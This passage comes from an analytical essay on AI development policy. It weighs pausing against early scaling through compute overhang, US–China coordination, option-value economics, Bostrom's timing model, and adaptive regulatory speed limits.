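| Anthropic's evaluators, waiting period and training delay | Voluntary commitment | A modest slowdown by one company |
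| California and New York laws | Enforceable law | Published safety plans and incident reports |

None of these measures limits how much compute a developer may use, so no government had to decide in 2026 whether to keep such a limit in place. Opinion did move quickly that year, though, and the outside evaluators and incident reports could help enforce a limit later. Lotz notes that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

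### How long restraint would have to last

Whether the third premise fails for political reasons depends partly on how much time safety needs. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" but believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

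The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. With this fallback, the plan does not depend entirely on Chinese cooperation, but it requires an American government willing to stop first, and the present one has shown no sign of that.

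Parrack is more optimistic about what the United States can do alone. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American laboratory could give up that extra speed to work on safety and still keep pace. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for other work.

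Parrack adds that haste has its own drawbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A lead is also worth little if China can steal the models, and American laboratories need time to protect them. Gan's figures support the emphasis on security. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months.

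But a lead makes some kinds of restraint safer than others. Gan compares what happens if the follower keeps racing while the leader follows different rules at home:

| What the leader does | Probability of catastrophe from either country's AI |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% |
| Uses 5 per cent of compute for capability research and 25 per cent for safety | 41% |
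| Limits the risk it creates each month | 97% |

The monthly limit lowers the danger from the leader's own AI, but most of the delay comes late in takeoff, so the follower catches up while both countries have very dangerous models. These numbers also assume that the first country to finish takeoff can somehow end the danger from the other country's AI. If it cannot, the 12-month pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 per cent, so one country can do little for its own safety without the other.

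Export controls complicate any attempt to do both. They preserve the advantage that lets the United States go slowly, and they lengthen the time China would need to catch up. But they also reduce what China would gain from an agreement that keeps it behind. In Gan's example, raising the leader's expected share of control from 50 to 55 per cent ends cooperation eight months sooner. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, suggested that if the United States wants help with safety while it restricts China's access to compute, Beijing might ask, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

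Carlsmith's worry about giving ground to authoritarian governments and Leicht's objection to a pause both apply most strongly to a long halt by one country, and less to a slowdown small enough for the leader to keep its lead. Such a slowdown is politically easier, but Lifland thinks it would gain far too little time.

### Whether the same doubt counts against early scaling

The case for scaling early also depends on politics, since it counts on developers slowing down together once AI becomes dangerous. If governments cannot keep a limit in place while AI is still fairly manageable, they seem unlikely to do so later, when an extra month of progress might decide which country dominates the world. If they did fail later, developers would have used up the early time without getting the careful period meant to make up for it.

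This reply counts against anyone who dismisses chip controls as politically hopeless and then relies on a coordinated slowdown during takeoff. But the two kinds of coordination differ, so someone could consistently think one is feasible and the other is not.

Visible danger may make agreement easier. Hadshar and Lintz expected legislators to act only once they had something to react to, and events in 2026 partly support this. Amodei changed position after the attack on Hugging Face, and the American and Chinese governments set up their channel within months. But an incident that shows how dangerous AI agents are also shows how useful they could be as weapons. The American government's main response was to ask the companies to regulate themselves.

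A later slowdown may also be shorter. If researchers learn most from the first capable systems, as Bostrom expects, developers might need to stop for only a few months. In most versions of Gan's example with a clear leader, an agreement can last that long. A cap that starts years before AGI has to survive several elections while the compute it holds back keeps growing. But a late agreement leaves less room for error, because models speed up research late in takeoff and a secret project could advance much further before inspectors found it.

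The number of developers also affects coordination. In 2023, when a handful of Western laboratories led the field, an early AGI might have arrived while they could still agree on a slowdown among themselves. That reason to hurry is weaker in late 2026, because Chinese developers are now months behind and Gan's results suggest that closer rivals have less time to respond to each other's breaches. If the gap keeps narrowing, waiting will make coordination harder still, but accelerating can also attract new competitors.

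Some people who favour early scaling do not rely on a later slowdown. Belrose expected continuous feedback to keep AI safe if capability rose smoothly. For someone who accepts this, doubt that governments would keep limits in place counts only against pausing, because their own plan relies on researchers correcting each generation of models in time. That plan does require alignment to be fairly easy.

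Opponents of acceleration can give a similar answer. A company that decides not to hurry doesn't create a legal cap that a later government could suddenly remove. Competitors may still take its place, and any compute it leaves unused adds a little to the overhang. But the fear of a sudden collapse applies much less to such a decision than to a ban that holds back years of accumulated compute.

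## The value of keeping options open

Nobody knows whether governments would keep limits on compute in place for as long as safety requires, so people have to choose a pace for AI development before they find out. The fourth premise, that it is better to risk a manageable harm than an irreversible one, is a rule for making that choice. Most of the support for it comes from economists' work on irreversible decisions.

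### Why waiting can be worth more than it looks

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that nobody could restore once a developer had built on it. Claude Henry published a similar idea the same year.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. In this example, with invented numbers, the dam would bring a benefit of 10 this decade. After that, it is equally likely to be worth 100 (if the valley has little ecological value) or −60 (if the valley contains important species). Biologists will know which in ten years.

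| Choice | This decade | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 20, the average of 100 and −60 | 30 |
| Wait, then decide without the biologists' findings | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, then build only if the findings are good | 0 | 50, the average of 100 and 0 | 50 |

An official who looked only at averages would compare 30 with 20 and build. But the government can wait for the findings, so it should compare 30 with 50. The *option value* of waiting is the difference between the last two rows, which is 30. In general it is

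E[max(*B*₁, *B*₀)] − max(E[*B*₁], E[*B*₀])

where *B*₁ is the later benefit with the dam, *B*₀ is the later benefit without it, and E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is the value of choosing after learning, and the second is the value of choosing before. The difference is never negative, because somebody who has learned something can always ignore it and make the original choice.

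Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that could build a factory has something like a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option. Fisher (1997) proved in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two theories measure the same quantity. This quantity does not depend on people disliking risk, so even a government that cared only about average outcomes should count it.

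An irreversible choice can still be the better one. If the dam brought 40 this decade instead of 10, building now would be worth 60 and waiting would still be worth 50. The economic argument is therefore weaker than the fourth premise requires, because it treats irreversibility as a drawback that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

### What waiting depends on

According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more. Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting. The findings must also arrive before the decision, and the decision maker must still be free to act on them.

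Suppose the biologists finish in time with probability *q*, and the government still controls the valley then with probability *s*. If either condition fails, the dam goes ahead without the findings, and waiting is worth only 20. If the two conditions are independent, waiting is worth 20 + 30*qs*, which is more than 30 only if *qs* is above one third. If *q* and *s* are both one half, *qs* is one quarter, which is too low.

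The same two conditions apply to an AI slowdown. Researchers must learn something important about the next models before the slowdown ends, and the people who slowed down must still be able to choose. They lose that choice if a rival has already built those models.

The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) distinguishes *independent learning*, which does not require development, from *dependent learning*, which does. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a seabed holds oil. If only development provides the information, the case for some development gets stronger.

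Supporters of early scaling think that learning about AI's dangers depends mostly on building more capable models. Amodei's view that researchers still have plenty to learn from today's models counts against this view in late 2026, although some of what they learn may not apply to later models.

Even if the supporters are right, they need to say how much development is necessary. Fisher and Hanemann point out that this depends on how quickly extra development stops producing new information. An oil company drills a few test wells before it builds a whole field of platforms. The AI equivalent might be a single, more capable model that its developer keeps on its own servers for study. That would provide much of the information without a general race to build larger models or a release that nobody could undo.

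### When both choices have irreversible costs

In the dam example, only building is irreversible. The OECD notes that the costs of a protective policy can be irreversible too, for example when companies buy equipment that has no other use. When both choices have irreversible costs, the prospect of learning more may favour either one.

Suppose a country could fit its power stations with filters that cost 10 and cannot be resold. The emissions have an even chance of being harmful. If they are, they do 8 units of damage in the first decade and 22 in the second. If the country installs the filters now, it pays 10. If it waits ten years and learns nothing, it suffers an average of 4 in damage and then pays 10 for the filters anyway, for a total of 14. So if it doesn't expect to learn anything new, it should install them now.

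Now suppose scientists will settle the question after ten years. The country still suffers average damage of 4 in the first decade, but it then buys filters only if the emissions are harmful, which costs 5 on average. The total is 9, so waiting is now better than installing the filters immediately. The prospect of learning favours polluting for ten more years, even though the damage from those years is irreversible.

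Climate economists debated the value of keeping options open in the 1990s. In 1996 Charles Kolstad analysed both the fact that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, which is a reason to cut emissions sooner, and the fact that companies cannot recover money spent on pollution controls, which is a reason to wait. The following year, Alistair and David Ulph showed that the usual conditions for favouring caution do not hold even in a simple model of global warming. One reason is that people can partly make up for today's emissions by cutting more later. Gases that stay in the atmosphere limit later choices only if people would eventually want to remove more than they can.

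Hurrying and delaying AI both cause irreversible losses, so a more useful question is which choice would leave people with more worthwhile decisions to make once they know more. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no decisions, but people who fear an overhang think waiting might make such a catastrophe more likely.

### How likely containment has to be

An example with invented numbers shows what this disagreement comes down to. Scaling now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Waiting carries a 10 per cent risk if *containment* holds, meaning that developers do not pour the accumulated compute into frontier work all at once. If containment fails, the risk is 30 per cent. When containment holds with probability *c*, the risk from waiting is

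10*c* + 30(1 − *c*) = 30 − 20*c*

per cent. This is below 20 only if *c* is more than one half.

Monitoring lowers the threshold even if it does nothing to prevent failures. Suppose that when inspectors catch a failure early, the other developers have time to respond, which lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 22. If inspectors catch half the failures early, the risk after a failure averages 26 per cent. Waiting is then better whenever *c* is above 37.5 per cent.

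| Share of failures that inspectors catch early | Average risk after a failure | How likely containment must be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | More than 50% |
| Half | 26% | More than 37.5% |
| All | 22% | More than 17% |

The last row also applies to a government that tests containment before relying on it. It could introduce a limit, check within a few months whether inspectors can account for the chips, and lift the limit if they cannot. Little compute would have accumulated by then, so the government would end up only two percentage points worse off than if it had scaled straight away. Economists call this option value, and it is a reason to find out early whether controls work.

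The thresholds are sensitive to the risk of scaling now. Without monitoring, if that risk is 15 per cent instead of 20, containment has to be more than 75 per cent likely for delay to be the better choice. If it is 25 per cent, a 25 per cent chance of containment is enough. Someone who considers the other losses from delay as bad as an extra percentage point of catastrophe risk would raise the original threshold from 50 to 55 per cent.

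In all these cases, the harm on both sides is the same catastrophe. Calling an overhang the manageable harm assumes that containment will probably hold, which is the third premise. Without that assumption, the fourth premise gives no reason to wait. On its own, the fourth premise contributes the value of being able to change course, as in the government's early test.

### Which option expires first

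Both sides can claim to be keeping options open. Waiting preserves the choice of when to scale. A company that has not yet trained a model can still train it next year, with better chips and more knowledge, but it cannot take back the weights once it has published them.

Scaling early keeps open the option to pause later, when there would be little compute overhang and researchers would have real systems to study.

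The option to scale is hard to lose completely because chips and methods do not disappear, though a permanent ban or a rival's decisive lead could end it. The option to scale *slowly* is more fragile, because every month of waiting adds compute that somebody could use all at once. In Gan's example of two rival countries, both would fund enough inspection for about the first 19 months of a pause.

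The option to pause expires as AI gets more dangerous. In Gan's 18-month takeoff scenario, waiting an extra month for safety research stops being worthwhile after about month 16. A company that waits for unmistakable evidence of danger may have only weeks to stop, and its competitors would have to stop too.

Which happens first therefore depends on how close takeoff is. If it is five years away, an agreement to pause today would probably weaken long before the option to pause during takeoff expired. If takeoff is about to begin, the option to pause usefully could disappear first. These dates come from illustrative models, but they match Gloor's view that the case for early scaling depends on transformative AI being some way off.

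Scaling too far may leave no chance to pause, which would make it harder to recover from than waiting too long. People who wait too long lose the chance of a gradual release and may face a dangerous race, but some of them could still respond by monitoring or slowing down. This favours waiting when takeoff is near, unless the race after a failed pause would be just as irreversible.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) use the value of keeping options open to defend a different policy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to spend almost without limit on the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate later. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody can yet predict its risks well. They also argue that regulations are hard to change once adopted, and note that personal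 computers soon made a 1992 American law on home audio recording mostly obsolete.

This preparation would help both sides, because trained inspectors make it easier to contain an overhang and to pause late in takeoff. But Winter and Bullock warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and that governments that start only once the danger is obvious may be too late to respond proportionately. If a government needs four years to prepare and dangerous AI arrives in two, money alone may not make up the difference. The government would also need more time, which acceleration takes away.

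### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's timing model supports moving quickly to AGI and pausing once it exists. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who needs a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient could die while waiting.

In the simplest version, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. Building it at once then increases average life expectancy as long as

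(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting can do better still, because safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. The best time to launch is when that risk reaches

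(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

At that point, another month of safety research saves as much expected life as people lose by waiting for it. The table gives some results when every future year of life counts equally.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
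| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Slow safety progress does not always justify a long wait. If a year of research barely reduces the risk, people who wait for it gain little and may die in the meantime.

Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from a later version, where he puts numbers on the burst of safety progress he expects just after AGI exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year during the ten years AGI would normally take. If people could choose any speed, the best plan would be to skip those ten years and then pause for 1.3 years, launching at a risk of about 10.5 per cent. If they could not speed up, they would launch nine years later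 at about 8.3 per cent.

This case for speed depends on people being able to pause at the right moment, but not on an overhang, because compute does not accumulate in the model. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead is only a few months. One company can speed up alone, but a pause of 1.3 years would need its competitors' agreement, which brings back the political problem that made containment doubtful.

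Bostrom also adds safety tests, so that the launch date depends on what people learn. In the version where AGI is five years away and early safety progress is slow, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In a version where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people launch sooner when the tests go well. The overall gain in value is small, between 0.06 and 3.6 per cent, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent tests that cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The tests have value only if decision makers are willing to act on the results.

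Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. This is his most disputed assumption, and it largely determines whether waiting is better. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10 per cent a year, the simple timing formula favours waiting only when the risk is above 19 per cent. That threshold drops to about 2 per cent if we assume that a catastrophe would also prevent the lives of future generations, and that those lives together count nine times as much as the lives of people alive today. Many people who care about the long-term future would give future generations far more weight.

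People alive today also care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want their children to flourish or humanity to continue after them, and would refuse a gamble with everyone's survival even if it raised their own life expectancy. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live, but that argument does not apply to people who value humanity's survival for its own sake.

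In his model, Bostrom also compares a good outcome with death and says little about worse possibilities, such as a small group using AI to rule everyone else permanently. Superintelligence may not be the only way to lengthen lives, either. In one of his scenarios with a 50 per cent starting risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if other medical advances cut death rates to 1 in 1,400 a year.

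Bostrom does not present the model as a complete guide to policy. He planned a second analysis focused on reducing extinction risk, but set it aside and wrote that it might never get done. The model is most useful for showing how much the best pace depends on whose interests count and on when safety research works best.

### Moving slowly while learning

There are options between scaling at full speed and stopping. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to start with the industries where the possible damage is smallest and expand from there.

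In their example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology cannot abandon it after a disaster. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption is slower for the better technology because a more powerful technology also does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay loses only a small part of the total benefits when they are growing quickly.

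These decades are a poor guide to an AI takeoff. The probability that a disaster is coming, *μ*, falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*) while none occurs, where *λ* is 0.05 in the example. After 20 years, *μ* has fallen from 20 to about 8 per cent, but after an 18-month takeoff it would still be almost 19 per cent. Just waiting to see whether anything goes wrong would teach people very little in that time, so a slowdown would have to produce information faster through research and testing.

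Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They acknowledge that early use may teach people about the dangers, which could justify experiments in a few industries. Their example concerns adoption rather than development, and the technology keeps improving while industries wait. Someone worried about a compute overhang would dispute their assumption that adopting it quickly later adds no danger.

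*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by scaling up. At each date, a company chooses how far to scale a technology, and it cannot undo earlier scaling. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if new evidence is bad. The company may gain more from success than society does, or bear less of the harm from failure, and a regulator does not know how much the company knows.

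The proposed solution is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns. Suppose the cap is 10 units this year. If tests go well, the regulator might raise it to 15 next year, and if they reveal a serious fault, it could keep the cap at 10. The company is always free to stay below the cap without penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company's private information and however strongly its interests favour risk. Because such a company is keener to scale than society is, any reason that keeps it below the cap is good enough for society too, so the regulator only has to worry about it scaling too fast.

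They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never want to abandon. Other rules can look good at the start but give the regulator a reason to change them once the technology has advanced. This partly answers the worry that governments will drop their limits. But the proof applies to a single regulator whose aims stay the same. A new government that cares less about safety could still remove the limit, and the model doesn't include foreign rivals, which might pressure a government to do so.

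The right cap depends on how much people learn from each kind of experience and how quickly they can reduce the danger, so the result does not support either immediate scaling or a long halt as a general rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, because people have learned a lot from further scaling and it has not caused significant harm.

Their speed limit would also need to change to deal with an overhang, because it restricts the level a company may reach by each date but not how far the company may move in one step. A company that stayed at 10 while the cap rose to 40 could jump straight to 40. This does no additional harm in the model, where the danger depends only on the level. If large jumps are themselves dangerous, the regulator also has to limit the size of each step.
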